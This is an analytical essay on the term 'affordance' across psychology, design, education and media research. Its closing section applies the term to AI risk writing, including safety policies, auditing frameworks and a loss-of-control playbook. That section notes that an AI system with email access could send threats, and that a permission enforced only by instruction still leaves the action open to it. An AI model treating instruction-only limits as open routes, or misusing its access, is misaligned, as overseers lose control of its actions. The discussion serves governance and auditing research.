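Rice and colleagues defend the method by pointing out, fairly, that self-reports are common in research on communication technology and that a standard set of questions lets researchers compare many people and organisations. They are less convincing when they call the approach consistent with both Gibson and Norman, since they report earlier in the same article that for Gibson an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it. They also present the seven-point scale as a way to capture degree, but a person who strongly agrees that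 something is possible is expressing certainty. She may be sure that she can edit a colleague's post and still need ten minutes to find the menu.

Rice and colleagues compared the six scales with how often people used various media. Just over half of the correlations were statistically significant, all of them positive, and the strongest was 0.27, between texting and pervasiveness. They suggest that people may perceive a possibility and choose not to act on it, or be unable to. That is correct on any definition that separates affordances from outcomes, but it also means that weak correlations with use can't count against the scales, and strong ones would do little to confirm them.

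Survey answers about affordances can also depend on who is answering. In *Platforms, People, and Perception*, Devito, Birnholtz and Hancock (2017) proposed a set of affordances for how people present themselves online and surveyed 193 users. Perceptions of these affordances varied with the platform and with users' experience and personality traits. The variation by experience may partly reflect real differences in affordances, in Gibson's sense, because practised users have skills that let them do more than beginners. Variation by personality is harder to interpret that way, because a cautious person and a bold one may have the same buttons and the same skill, and differ only in what they think they can get away with.

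Researchers can measure perceived affordances with some reliability, at least in one company in one year. Measuring affordances themselves would take a second source of evidence, such as a trial or a record of permissions, which should be easy to get for a simple question like whether an employee can edit a post.

### Does the word now mean any feature or possibility?

The complaint is accurate for some published work but not for the whole literature. Writers have called hashtags affordances, and the definition that Ronzhyn and colleagues offered as a remedy includes imagined properties. But Strong and colleagues made a checkable claim about clinics, and Kelly and colleagues defined affordances as action possibilities that depend on an agent's capabilities before they discussed any features.

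How common each kind of usage is remains uncertain, because the samples are selective. Mesgari and colleagues started from three top journals and say they wanted significant works, not an exhaustive list. *Human interaction with the physical world*, a newer review of how the term's meaning changed over time, covers 56 influential papers, 14 from each decade, found by searching titles for "affordance" or "affordances" and starting from the most cited. Writers who put the word in a title have probably thought about it. A title search misses papers that only mention in passing that an app "has useful affordances", and Bucher and Helmond found that "affordance" often meant "feature" in passing mentions. Reviews of prominent papers may therefore understate how loosely the term is used.

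On the other hand, the stricter a reviewer's definition, the more errors the review will find. The psychologist Harry Heft wrote that a pen on a college president's desk may be graspable for him, given the size of his hand, but is not a pen he ought to pick up. Mesgari and colleagues count ownership and morality among the things that define what an environment affords, so they would consider a study of hand size alone incomplete. A reader who keeps to Gibson's example of grasping could answer that the pen affords grasping to any hand that fits it, and that whether one should take it is a separate question.

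Rice and colleagues rejected "multitasking" but kept "persistence" in their survey. Multitasking fits Gibson's definition of an affordance better than persistence does, since a person can answer email during a conference call with some media and not others.

A better test would take a random sample of sentences containing "affordance" from a whole field, including papers on other subjects, and have several people classify them independently using one published definition. The results would estimate how often the field uses the word to mean a feature, and the rate of disagreement among the classifiers would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the definition.

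## Should the word be abandoned, or can it be repaired?

Some researchers have concluded that "affordance" should be abandoned. Parchoma (2014), in *The contested ontology of affordances*, attributed the calls to abandon it to the different ways disciplines apply it, and added that the word has become so familiar that readers often miss how its definitions have changed. Others have tried to repair it. Both groups mostly argue about the word in general, but a writer has to decide whether a particular sentence needs it.

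### A replacement check

A writer can test whether a sentence needs "affords" or "affordance" by replacing it with a plainer word ("has", "allows", "makes easier" or "suggests") and looking for a situation in which the new sentence would be true and the old one false. If the writer finds no such situation for one of these words, that word was good enough. If the writer finds one for each of the four, the original sentence made a claim that none of them expresses.

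Wright and Parchoma's (2011) review of research on learning with mobile phones, *Technologies for learning?*, quotes a list of "mobile-specific affordances, such as GPS tagging, and built-in cameras". This could be reworded as "phones have GPS tagging and built-in cameras" without changing which phones it describes. The word "affordances" adds only the impression that somebody has checked what pupils can do with the phone.

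A sentence that needs the word is "The library affords a wheelchair user getting to the upper floor on her own."

| Replacement | When the new sentence is true and the original false | What the replacement loses |
|---|---|---|
| The library *has* a lift | The lift is too narrow for her chair | The user |
| The library *allows* her to go up | No rule forbids it, but there are only stairs | Her ability |
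| The library *makes* going up *easier* | A ramp replaces the first half of the stairs | The limit between possible and impossible |
| The library *suggests* that she can go up | A wheelchair sign points to a broken lift | The difference between a sign and a fact |

In all four situations she is still downstairs.

Passing the check shows that a sentence makes a definite claim, but not that the claim requires the word "affordance", since "she can get to the upper floor on her own" makes the same claim in ordinary English. The noun is most useful in general statements, such as Warren's finding that people judge steps by what the steps afford them. Without the noun, Warren would have had to spell out the relation between a step and a climber each time he referred to it.

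### Conole and Dyke's taxonomy

In 2004 Gráinne Conole and Martin Dyke tried to make the concept useful to teachers, who they thought were often unclear about how to use computers and the internet well. Their taxonomy of what these technologies afford included accessibility, speed of change, diversity, communication and collaboration, reflection, and multimodal and non-linear learning.

Boyle and Cook (2004), in *Understanding and using technological affordances*, complained that Conole and Dyke had started using the term before analysing it. They could not see how "speed of change" could act as an affordance. They also thought that Conole and Dyke tended to hope benefits would emerge, citing their claim that "perhaps" new forms of reflection would arise from digital text. They found Gibson's concept an odd fit with social constructivism, the theory behind Conole and Dyke's taxonomy, because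 Gibson held that people discover affordances rather than construct them.

Conole and Dyke (2004) replied in the same issue of the journal. They defended "speed of change" as "an inherent and important characteristic of technologies", but an inherent characteristic is a feature, and "Technologies have a high speed of change" expresses it fully without the word "affordance". They had in mind a student finding her way through information that keeps changing, and they could have written that a search engine affords her finding this year's figures. That sentence would pass the check, and a teacher could test it in a lesson.

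Conole and Dyke listed the opportunities a technology gives teachers and weighed them against the difficulties. Boyle and Cook's hardest question was what the concept of affordance added to that list. Conole and Dyke replied that making affordances explicit helps teachers choose well, but a plain list of opportunities and difficulties does that too.

Conole and Dyke made a better defence of the word elsewhere in their reply. They said design writers tend to think about how people should use a thing, whereas they themselves cared about every possible use, including uses its makers never foresaw. Their example is Google, which indexed the web for its searches using links that people had put on pages for readers to follow. They also mention teachers who used presentation software, which suits lecturing, to make classroom quiz shows. "Affordance" describes such uses better than "function" or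 "purpose", which imply the designer's intention. In Gibson's sense, the links afforded indexing to anyone with the programs and computers to do it, before anybody thought of it.

### Oliver's case against the word

Martin Oliver made a fuller case for giving up the word in *The Problem with Affordance* (2005). He criticised Gibson's version and Norman's separately, so a defender can't answer him by switching from one to the other.

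Oliver held that Gibson's version depends on an untenable account of perception, in which meanings lie in the environment and the perceiver adds nothing to them. He also objected to defining affordances as "possible" actions. He argued that nobody can say everything that is possible with a thing without exhaustively describing the thing and the people who might use it. Without that description, he said, the concept "becomes speculative rather than analytic" (quoted in Bezemer, 2023, *What modes can and cannot do*). A cautious researcher could still report that a certain thing afforded something to a certain person on a certain occasion, but Oliver thought so narrow a claim was trivial.

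Oliver objected that Norman's account leaves out the object. As Matei (2020) reports the argument in *What is affordance theory and how can it be used*, if affordances are clues that a designer provides and a user interprets, then the designer is in effect an author and the user a reader. Oliver concluded that researchers should study how people design technology and how they interpret it, and that they do not need the term "affordance" to do so.

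The objection about perception is the weakest of these, because the definition of an affordance doesn't depend on direct perception. A claim about one possible action also doesn't require a list of all the others. Warren could find the highest step people could climb without knowing what else they can do with a step, and his result was general because it covered anyone whose leg length he could measure. Oliver's demand for a complete list is fair only when a writer claims to supply one, as a writer nearly does with a title like "the affordances of mobile phones".

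His criticism of Norman is fair when applied to the 1988 book. Norman later answered part of it by separating signifiers, which people interpret, from affordances, which belong to the object and its user. Matei instead proposes that researchers treat on-screen affordances as symbols, with features as the nouns of a language and actions as its verbs. In support, he argues that if affordances are perceptions, then Norman's "perceived affordances" are "perceived perceptions", which is nonsense. But Gibson held that affordances are what an animal can perceive, not the perceptions themselves, so Norman's phrase makes sense.

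Conole and Dyke's example exposes a gap in Oliver's alternative. Before anyone used links to index the web, a researcher who studied only how people designed and interpreted links would have had no reason to mention the possibility. Oliver could answer that nobody else would have mentioned it either, and that writing about it beforehand would have been speculation. The two sides disagree about whether to assert a possibility before anyone has acted on it. Doing so is worthwhile if there is some independent way to predict the possibility, as Warren did with his model of climbing and as engineers do with bridges. Writers on educational technology seldom have such a model, so Oliver's scepticism suits his own field better than psychology.

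Wright and Parchoma, who largely agree with Oliver, tested one of these claims, that phones afford learning "anytime, anywhere", which many writers in their field assert. They used an iPhone and an HTC Desire to fetch research articles from a university library that advertised mobile access. They managed it, but many attempts failed because the network dropped, the library's login didn't work, a document downloaded only in part, or a phone ran out of power. The small screens made text hard to read, and in bright sunlight they couldn't read it at all.

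They take these breakdowns as evidence that "affordance" hides a complicated system of people, machines and institutions. The trial also supports a conclusion more favorable to the word. They could run it because someone had claimed that people with a phone and a library account can read an article anywhere, which turned out to be only sometimes true. They also note that advocates stress that learners already own phones, yet in nine of the ten most-cited papers, all small pilot projects, the researchers had picked the device. Those studies tell us little about what pupils can do with their own phones.

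Researchers in Oliver's field kept using the word after his article appeared. Six years later, Wright and Parchoma still found it prevalent in work on mobile learning, and Aagaard (2018) later analysed the affordances of laptops.

### Kress and the problem of aptness

The linguist Gunther Kress helped found social semiotics, the study of how people make signs in particular social settings. He was interested in "modes" such as speech, writing, image and gesture, and picked up the word "affordance" in conversation with Jon Ogborn, a professor of science education. It suited a point Ogborn liked to make about materials, that "one cannot do whatever one wishes; the real world hits back". The word appears 26 times in a book Kress wrote with colleagues in 2001, 66 times in one from 2003 and 95 times in one from 2010. By then he called it the foremost term in his theory.

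Jeff Bezemer, who wrote 22 papers and a book with Kress, thinks Kress's theory would be better without the word "affordance". Kress looked at which material a 2002 science textbook put in pictures and which in writing, and concluded that the pictures showed the material best suited to pictures. Bezemer sees no way to disprove this. If using an image is always taken to show that an image was apt, then every textbook confirms the theory, including one whose illustrator chose badly.

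According to Bezemer, the word "affordance" also changed the questions Kress asked. In 1993, before he adopted it, Kress wrote about his four-year-old son, who drew seven circles and said "this is a car". Kress asked why, and concluded that wheels mattered most to the child and that circles resemble wheels. Later he asked what images can do in general, but answering that would not explain the drawing, because understanding it requires knowing the boy and the occasion. Bezemer proposes going back to the earlier question and explaining each sign by its material, the local conventions, the audience and the maker's own experience.

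His criticism about evidence seems right, and it applies beyond semiotics. It is circular to infer an affordance from what people did and then use the affordance to explain why they did it. But this is an objection to the method, and Kress's own best example shows how a researcher could avoid the circle. Kress observed that a writer who says a plant cell has a nucleus must choose a verb that relates the two, but needn't say where the nucleus is. Someone drawing the cell has to put the dot somewhere, and a viewer may fairly take that as the nucleus's position. A teacher could give the sentence to one class and the drawing to another, ask both where the nucleus lies, and compare the answers. The drawing might mislead pupils into thinking that every nucleus sits where the dot does, in which case an image would be a poor choice for conveying that fact, regardless of what the textbook used.

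Such a study might not need the word "affordance". Kress wrote that drawing "forces" him to commit to a position, and "forces" is clearer there than "affords".

### Saying how strongly

Writers who want to keep the word can define it in each article. This removes ambiguity within the article if they keep to the definition, but many don't. It doesn't help readers compare articles that define the word differently.

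Jenny Davis, the sociologist who defended the word against Oliver, proposed a more ambitious repair. In a 2015 post for The Society Pages, she acknowledged the complaint that people use "affordance" too widely for it to have analytic value, but answered that the word is still essential. She proposed four verbs to specify how a technology affords something as well as what it affords. Facebook *requests* a profile picture, which new users can skip, but it *demanded* that they choose a gender category to sign up. A coffee machine that takes single-use pods *allows* its owner to run water through the same pod twice. Facebook *encourages* posting by putting a box with the question "What's on your mind?" in the middle of the page.

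Davis and her colleague James Chouinard later added "discourage" and "refuse", along with three conditions: whether the person perceives what the technology can do, whether she has the skill to use it, and whether her culture and institutions support this. Nathan Jurgenson, a reader of the original post, had already raised a similar point by asking for whom a request is a request and not a demand.

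Davis builds a theory from the practice of replacing "affords" with a more exact verb, and keeps "affordance" as the name for the whole family. Readers can then tell a claim that a site lets users post from a claim that it pushes them to. But "encourages" covers both making an action easy and making it appealing, and the second brings back the felt pull that Gibson had kept out. The scheme's conditions have a similar effect, because if an action counts as afforded only when the person perceives it, there can be no hidden affordances.

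Davis's verbs also obscure a disagreement with Gibson. A student asked Davis how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope strung along a boundary, since both seemed to afford the same thing in different ways. Davis and her class decided that the fence tells you to stay out and the rope politely asks. In Gibson's sense, the two afford different things, because an adult can step over the rope but not the fence. Both do convey a message from the owner. Objects don't make requests, and "Facebook demands a gender category" is shorthand for a decision made by people at the company, so Oliver's advice to study designers is useful here.

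Davis's verbs are still vague, and having more categories creates more borderline cases. A website where one click accepts tracking and refusing takes four screens could be said either to allow refusal or to discourage it. Davis herself says that people can get round a demand, for instance by breaking the locks on an iPhone, so even her strongest verb has no sharp boundary with the next. Researchers who study platforms often cite the scheme, but a citation is weak evidence of adoption, as McGrenere and Ho found with papers that cited Gibson and then followed Norman.

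### Formal definitions

A more technical repair is to define the word so exactly that it cannot be used loosely. Turvey and Chemero aimed to do this for psychology, and two recent papers attempt it for designers and logicians.

Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, start from a theory on which people make the best decisions they can with limited time, memory and information. They distinguish external affordances, the actions that are physically feasible for a given person, from internal affordances, which are the person's own inferences about them. An internal affordance has three parts:

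⟨action, confidence, predicted utility⟩

Confidence is how likely a person thinks she is to succeed, and predicted utility is how good she expects the result to be. You are confident that you could tap a stranger on the head, for example, but you don't do it because you expect the result to be bad. People form these estimates by recognising familiar features or by imagining the movement, and revise them when an attempt succeeds or fails. Liao and Holz claim that the account unifies sixteen kinds of affordance that earlier writers named, including perceived, hidden, sequential, social and cultural ones.

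Liao and Holz tested the theory on eight people aged 25 to 30, who answered questions about imagined situations. In one, a sturdy plank lay between two buildings, with $100 at the far end. With a safety net below, all eight said they could cross. Without the net, above a drop of several hundred feet, five said they couldn't, and three said they could but wouldn't. Liao and Holz conclude that the participants' confidence stayed the same and the predicted utility fell. But the five who said they couldn't cross may have meant that they wouldn't, or they may have thought that fear would spoil their balance, which would be a loss of confidence. The question "Do you think you can cross?" doesn't separate these two possibilities, although the theory is meant to.

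The other tests have similar trouble. Participants would not pay $1 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 but would pay it for a one-in-ten chance. They could have bought either ticket, so their answers show sensible betting, not a difference in what they could do. Six of the eight decided that an egg would no longer break once they imagined the room, and themselves, covered in thick sponge. Liao and Holz take this as evidence that people infer affordances inside a mental model, since the egg had not changed. But the room had changed, and an egg dropped on sponge is harder to break, so a follower of Gibson would expect the same answers.

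Separating external from internal affordances removes the central ambiguity between Gibson's sense and Norman's perceived affordances, if writers keep the adjectives. But Liao and Holz are inconsistent about what "external" means. In their introduction, an external affordance depends on "a given actor", but later they call external affordances inherent properties of objects and classify Chemero's relations as internal. Yet a relation between an actor and an object can hold regardless of what the actor infers, as when a chair is too high for an infant. They address vagueness by replacing a yes-or-no answer with degrees of belief. This describes a hesitant climber well, but it doesn't settle whether a step she manages seven times in ten counts as feasible.

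Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Logic of Affordances*, use set theory. For them an affordance is a relation among three things:

φ ⊆ A × O × E

A is a set of actors, O a set of objects and E a set of environments, each described by a table of properties. The relation φ contains every combination of actor, object and environment in which the action is possible. For dunking a basketball, the tables list the players' heights and agility, the size and weight of the balls, and the games each playground is equipped for. A tall, agile player with a proper ball can't dunk on a playground with no hoop. Chemero's relation had two terms, and adding the third separates the object from the environment.

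The notation enforces some of what Evans and colleagues asked for with their criteria. "GPS tagging" can't be an affordance in it, because a feature is only an entry in the table of objects. It also exposes an ambiguity that the other repairs miss. Suppose that someone says a park affords dogs fetching sticks. Gruszczyński and colleagues distinguish two claims, which they write with two operators:

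- *Possibility:* the park is in ⟨φ⟩(dogs, sticks) if at least one dog can fetch at least one stick there.
- *Sufficiency:* the park is in φ(dogs, sticks) if every dog can fetch every stick there.

Many sentences about what a technology affords leave unclear how difficult the action is. "The site affords users deleting their data" may mean that a determined user has managed it, or that anybody can.

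They also have a method for unclear cases. In their example, two players are both 181 cm tall with professional agility, but only one can dunk. The two have identical entries in the tables, so on the recorded facts it is possible, but not certain, that a player of this description can dunk. Logicians call this a rough set. It handles ignorance well, but vagueness is a different problem. They suggest that the second player may have a knee injury, and adding a column for injuries would settle the matter, whereas no extra column would settle whether 9:40 belongs to the rush hour. Their own categories of agility (low, standard, high and professional) also have vague edges, and the method assumes that somebody has already drawn the lines between them.

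Formal notation doesn't prevent imprecision in the prose around it either. Gruszczyński and colleagues define φ as a set of possibilities, yet they explain some of their formulas by saying that a dog "fetches" a stick-like object, which is an outcome. They decline to say what affordances "really" are and leave the logic, with its rules of inference, to future work. Their paper dates from December 2025 and Liao and Holz's from March of that year, so it is too early to expect much adoption of either. The definitions of Turvey, Stoffregen and Chemero have been available for decades, and most writers on design and media still don't use them.

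### Separate words

Norman's repair was to use a separate word, "signifier", for the perceptible cues that designers had been calling affordances. This is the easiest repair to learn, and it removes that ambiguity completely for anyone who adopts it. However, some designers went on calling their arrows and buttons affordances. The repair also doesn't address the confusion of affordances with features or outcomes, though English already has those words.

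Adding an adjective is a less effective way to split a word than introducing a new term. Liao and Holz's sixteen kinds of affordance include "negative affordance", for things that deter people, such as a locked door or a high-voltage sign. The locked door prevents an action, but the sign only warns against it, so the phrase covers both a case with no affordance and a case where there may well be one. The original problem also returns if a reader drops the adjective, which can't happen with "signifier" because it is a separate word.

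Splitting the word into several terms does not remove vagueness. For example, a grey button may be so faint that it is unclear whether it signifies anything.

### Do loose edges matter?

Many useful concepts lack precise boundaries. Biologists have several definitions of "species" and can't always agree whether two populations belong to one. Doctors argue about which conditions are diseases. Both groups still use their words, and biologists would never have started studying particular species if they had waited for a perfect definition. Perhaps researchers should accept similar imprecision in "affordance", particularly if the word helps them notice things, as it helped Conole and Dyke notice uses that no designer had planned.

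Oliver, quoted by Wright and Parchoma, thought inconsistency matters even if a term is productive, because incoherent terms give "a false impression of research coherence, hiding (not resolving) problems". For example, two studies of "the affordances of phones" look as if they could be combined, even when one lists components and the other reports what pupils managed to do.

The comparison with species justifies tolerating borderline cases of affordance, but not calling a camera an affordance. Biologists who disagree about how to classify gulls all agree that a beak isn't a species, and calling a camera an affordance is the same kind of mistake.

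That is a reason to keep the word for sentences like the one about the library and to write "has" or "suggests" elsewhere. But there is still a case for abandoning it. If most people in a writer's field take "affordance" to mean a feature, they will read her sentence that way however precisely she meant it, and "a wheelchair user can get upstairs on her own" is safer.

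## What does the word mean in writing about AI risk?

Suppose a town council connects a chatbot to its email server. The chatbot lets a clerk who speaks no Polish answer a letter in Polish, and the server lets the chatbot send the answer. Both cases fit Gibson's pattern for an affordance, but the chatbot is part of the surroundings in the first and the agent in the second. A proposal to "limit the chatbot's affordances" could therefore mean limiting what clerks can do with the chatbot or what the chatbot can do with the server.

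Writers on AI risk use "affordance" in two ways. Those who study ethics and government tend to ask what AI offers people. Those who audit AI systems, or who fear that people will lose control of them, tend to ask what an AI system's surroundings offer it, and they have changed the definition more.

### What AI offers people

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, want researchers to stop writing about "AI" in government as if it were one thing. They sort systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. They separate the classes by "affordance thresholds", so a technical difference counts only if it changes what somebody can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic behind it. The difference between statistical methods such as random forests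 and support vector machines doesn't count, because an official would interpret the output of either in the same way.

Under the rule, a researcher must name an actor and an action, which much of the field had not done. In a sample of recent, highly cited papers, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31 per cent motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another. A paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a benefits calculator that follows written rules. A claimant can contest a written rule far more easily than a score that nobody can explain.

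A gain in predictive accuracy can cross a threshold, though Rystrøm and colleagues give it as an example of a change that doesn't. If software misreads one word in five on handwritten claim forms, staff have to retype every form. If a new version misreads one word in a thousand, the office can process the forms without retyping them. Similarly, lowering a stair by a few centimetres matters only to a climber near her limit. Their rule is sound, but one has to apply it to accuracy too, case by case.

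They also lapse from it when they give the affordance of hand-coded systems as "efficiency and traceability", since efficiency is an outcome and traceability is a property of the records. Elsewhere they keep the distinctions well. They write that "open-weights" language models, which an organisation can run on its own machines, can afford a public body the processing of sensitive data, and add that this doesn't mean anyone uses them that way.

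Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, extend the concept from action to imagination. They use "aspirational affordance" for the way shared concepts, images and narratives enable or constrain what people aspire to. They note that stairs may not afford climbing to a wheelchair user, and argue that what culture affords also depends on its audience. For example, a person must know how to read to perceive what a novel affords.

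Fazelpour and Magnani describe how images and stories can influence which futures seem attainable, even when nobody has argued for those futures. People consider only a few of the many futures they could imagine. Seeing a possibility depicted makes it easier to recall, and people tend to judge easily recalled things as more likely. Fazelpour and Magnani think AI deserves particular attention because people meet its suggestions in private, personalised conversations that nobody else can criticise. Studios, advertisers and scientists also use AI, so it influences people who never open a chatbot, and a few companies control most of it.

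They call the resulting damage "aspirational harm". It occurs when AI distorts or diminishes the shared stock of ideas, leaving people less able to imagine possibilities that matter to them. They distinguish it from demeaning a group and from denying its members jobs or services. Suppose an AI career adviser encourages girls to study science by describing successful women, all of them resilient and at ease in male-dominated workplaces. Nobody is demeaned or turned away, but a girl who is neither resilient nor at ease in such workplaces is given no picture of a science career for someone like her.

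In an informal test, Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E for pictures of Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. The pictures showed holographic tablets and drones but no social or political change, although schoolgirls had been central to the protests against Iran's compulsory hijab.

Their account keeps much of Gibson's theory. They take no side in the dispute over what kind of thing an affordance is, but they insist that it depends on the person as well as the artefact. They also distinguish an affordance from noticing it and from acting on it. For example, a visitor may see that a website's consent form steers her towards accepting all cookies, and still refuse them.

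Imagining, however, has no limit comparable to the highest step someone can climb. A girl who looks at the drones can still picture her school without a compulsory hijab. The drones may change how readily that picture comes to mind, but this is closer to what ecological psychologists call an invitation than to an affordance. The test also examined only what the system produced, and Fazelpour and Magnani themselves cite research showing that biased portrayals do not reliably predict what viewers come to believe. To learn whether the pictures narrow anyone's imagination, a researcher could show them to one of two groups, ask both to describe the school in 2040, and compare the answers.

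The philosopher Michael Klenk goes further from possibility towards inclination. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems have an affordance he calls "experience-as-real", meaning that they invite users to experience the output as if a person had produced it. He opens with a woman in a café who confides in an old friend, and the friend is a chatbot. For Klenk, an affordance makes certain responses natural for users. In Gibson's sense, a chatbot affords being confided in even to a user who feels no urge to do it, and whether many people feel the urge is a separate question that a survey could answer. (Klenk sets existential risk aside, because that debate concerns systems that become radically unlike humans.)

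### What a safety policy affords a chief executive

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, ask what a company's safety policy affords the company's leaders. They study the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which describes how OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

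They compared the document with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature, to see which risks it covers. To see what it lets people do, they examined its provisions for three parties: the chief executive or a person he designates, an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They labelled each provision with a verb such as "requests", "demands" or "allows", taken from a scheme by Davis, a co-author of the analysis, and Chouinard.

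They report three findings:

- *The Framework requests evaluation of a few risks and demands none.* It calls for some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and for research alone in three more, and leaves the other eighteen optional.
- *It encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.* OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the document, and had earlier released its o1 model with "Medium" ratings.
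- *It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous systems,* especially if competitors do so. He can overrule the advisory group or decide without it.

The first finding concerns only one document. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and deception. The short form of the third finding omits some conditions, which they quote in an endnote. OpenAI may relax a safeguard in response to a competitor only if it judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says so publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor.

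One can see how much of this depends on the concept by replacing the verbs, as with "affords". The right-hand column below gives an ordinary equivalent for each label.

| Provision | Label | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership can decide without the advisory group | "Allows" for leadership, "refuses" for the group | Leadership may, and the group may not stop it |
| Leadership can approve or reject the group's advice | "Allows" rejection | Leadership may |
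| The board may reverse a decision | "Requests" intervention | The board may |
| Leadership appoints the group's members | "Requests" that leadership decide alone | Leadership appoints them |
| OpenAI drops the "low" and "medium" levels | "Encourages" release without more safeguards | OpenAI need not add safeguards |

The labels help in the first row. The sentence there gives power to one party and withholds it from another, and reading it once for each party makes that hard to miss. But lawyers do the same with "may" and "may not", and those words would work equally well here. In the third row, the labels are worse than the original wording. "May" gives the board a power it can leave unused, just as "can" does for the leadership in the row above, but Coggins and colleagues label the board's power a request and the leadership's a permission. A reader who saw only the labels would think the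 document urges the board to step in.

"Encourages" has no simple equivalent among words like "should" and "may", so it could express something they don't. Here the claim of encouragement is based on the removal of two levels from a document. The removal supports saying that OpenAI permits itself to release such systems without extra safeguards, but showing that it encourages their release would require evidence of how people at the company responded.

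The verb "demand" raises a different problem. Part of Coggins and colleagues' reason for finding no demands is that the Framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But a statute is also a text, and they recommend the same analysis for the EU's AI Act. A statute is binding because courts and regulators enforce it, and Coggins and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse the regulatory environment. They also describe "demand" and "refuse" as the two verbs that nobody can work around. If being a PDF prevents the Framework from demanding anything of the chief executive, it should also prevent the Framework from refusing the advisory group anything.

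Their main conclusion, that the document guarantees very little, holds despite these objections, because anyone can reach it by reading the provisions. In the online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic reaches a similar verdict without any affordance vocabulary, complaining that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

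The findings may soon be out of date. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Researchers will have to repeat the analysis to learn what the rewritten policy permits.

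### What surroundings offer an AI system

Roboticists treated machines as the agent long before anyone audited chatbots, and some of them stayed close to Gibson. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines affordances as the actions available to an agent in its environment, and takes three attributes from an earlier review by Horton and colleagues. An affordance depends on the agent's capabilities, exists whether or not the agent can perceive it, and does not change with the agent's needs or goals. These attributes are consistent with Gibson's account, and they suit robots well because a robot's gripper has a span just as a hand does.

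*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a newer account of AI as an agent, keeps less of the original concept. It describes a self-driving car as perceiving affordances such as stopping for pedestrians, and it makes an affordance depend on the agent's "capabilities and intentions". By that definition, a gap in traffic would stop affording the car a left turn once the car no longer intended to turn left.

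The definition that has spread in AI safety comes from work on auditing. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to trace the causes of an AI system's effects on the world so that auditors could check each one. One of these causes is the system's "available affordances", the environmental resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. Their standard example is internet access, but they also include the number of people a system interacts with and the tools and interfaces through which it acts.

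Sharkey and colleagues separate affordances from capabilities, which they divide into three sets:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* add what it could do after obtaining further affordances from its present position.

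A model saved to a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A model without an internet connection may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but not the contextual capability. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator online, so this addition is one of its reachable capabilities.

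The calculator is a borderline case. If the model is already online, the calculator is arguably one of its available resources, which would make the addition one of its contextual capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues don't say how many steps away a resource must be before it stops being available. Gaver's sequential affordances raise the same difficulty, which an auditor can settle by convention.

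Sharkey and colleagues depart further from Gibson when they call absolute capabilities and available affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can grow while the other stays fixed. In Gibson's sense the two can't be independent, because an affordance already includes the ability to use it. For Sharkey and colleagues, an internet connection is an available affordance even for a system that lacks the ability to use it. Their sense of the word therefore describes a feature of the surroundings, like the height of a step.

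Gibson's concept has not disappeared from their framework, however, but has moved to another term. Gruszczyński and colleagues write Chemero's relation as R ⊆ U × E, where U is the set of an agent's abilities and E the set of features of its environment. Their notation matches the auditing terms fairly closely:

| Part of the relation | Auditing term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature in E | Available affordance | The system has an internet connection |
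| An ability in U | Absolute capability | It would be able to browse if connected |
| The relation R holds between them | Contextual capability | It can browse now |

A contextual capability, as Sharkey and colleagues use the term, is nearly what Gibson called an affordance, although they attribute it to the system and he attributed it to the environment, or to both. Their absolute capabilities don't exactly match abilities in Chemero's sense. Absolute capabilities cover what a system could do with any affordances at all, including six-digit addition that a calculator would do for it, whereas Chemero's abilities belong to the agent.

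They keep other parts of Gibson's definition intact. They distinguish affordances from "propensities", which are what a system tends to do, and from behaviours, which are what it actually does. A chatbot that refuses to write something harmful, though it is capable of writing it, is showing a propensity. An affordance therefore doesn't depend on what the system wants or what results. Gibson's phrase "for good or ill" does change its meaning, because he meant good or ill for the animal, while auditors worry about harm to everybody else.

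The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the definition almost unchanged. Charlotte Stix had co-written the auditing framework, and both works come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The Playbook separates a system's intrinsic factors, which are its capabilities and propensities, from three extrinsic ones. These are where and for what purpose people deploy the system, its affordances, and its permissions, which authorise it to use its capabilities through the available affordances. A system may be able to reach a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish one, or it may have permission to publish but no access to the site.

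In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues recommend that decision-makers consider every action that an affordance could enable. "Affordance" here means a resource, such as email access, which can enable sending threats as well as invoices. In Gibson's sense, an affordance is itself the possibility of an action, so it would be odd to ask which actions it enables.

The line between affordance and permission depends on how the permission is enforced. If the site's software rejects any post from the system's account, the site does not afford the system publishing. If the developers have only instructed the system not to publish, the site still affords publishing, just as an open door with a "no entry" sign still affords entry. Stix and colleagues describe permissions both as authorisations and as what the developers enable a system to do, so their wording covers both cases.

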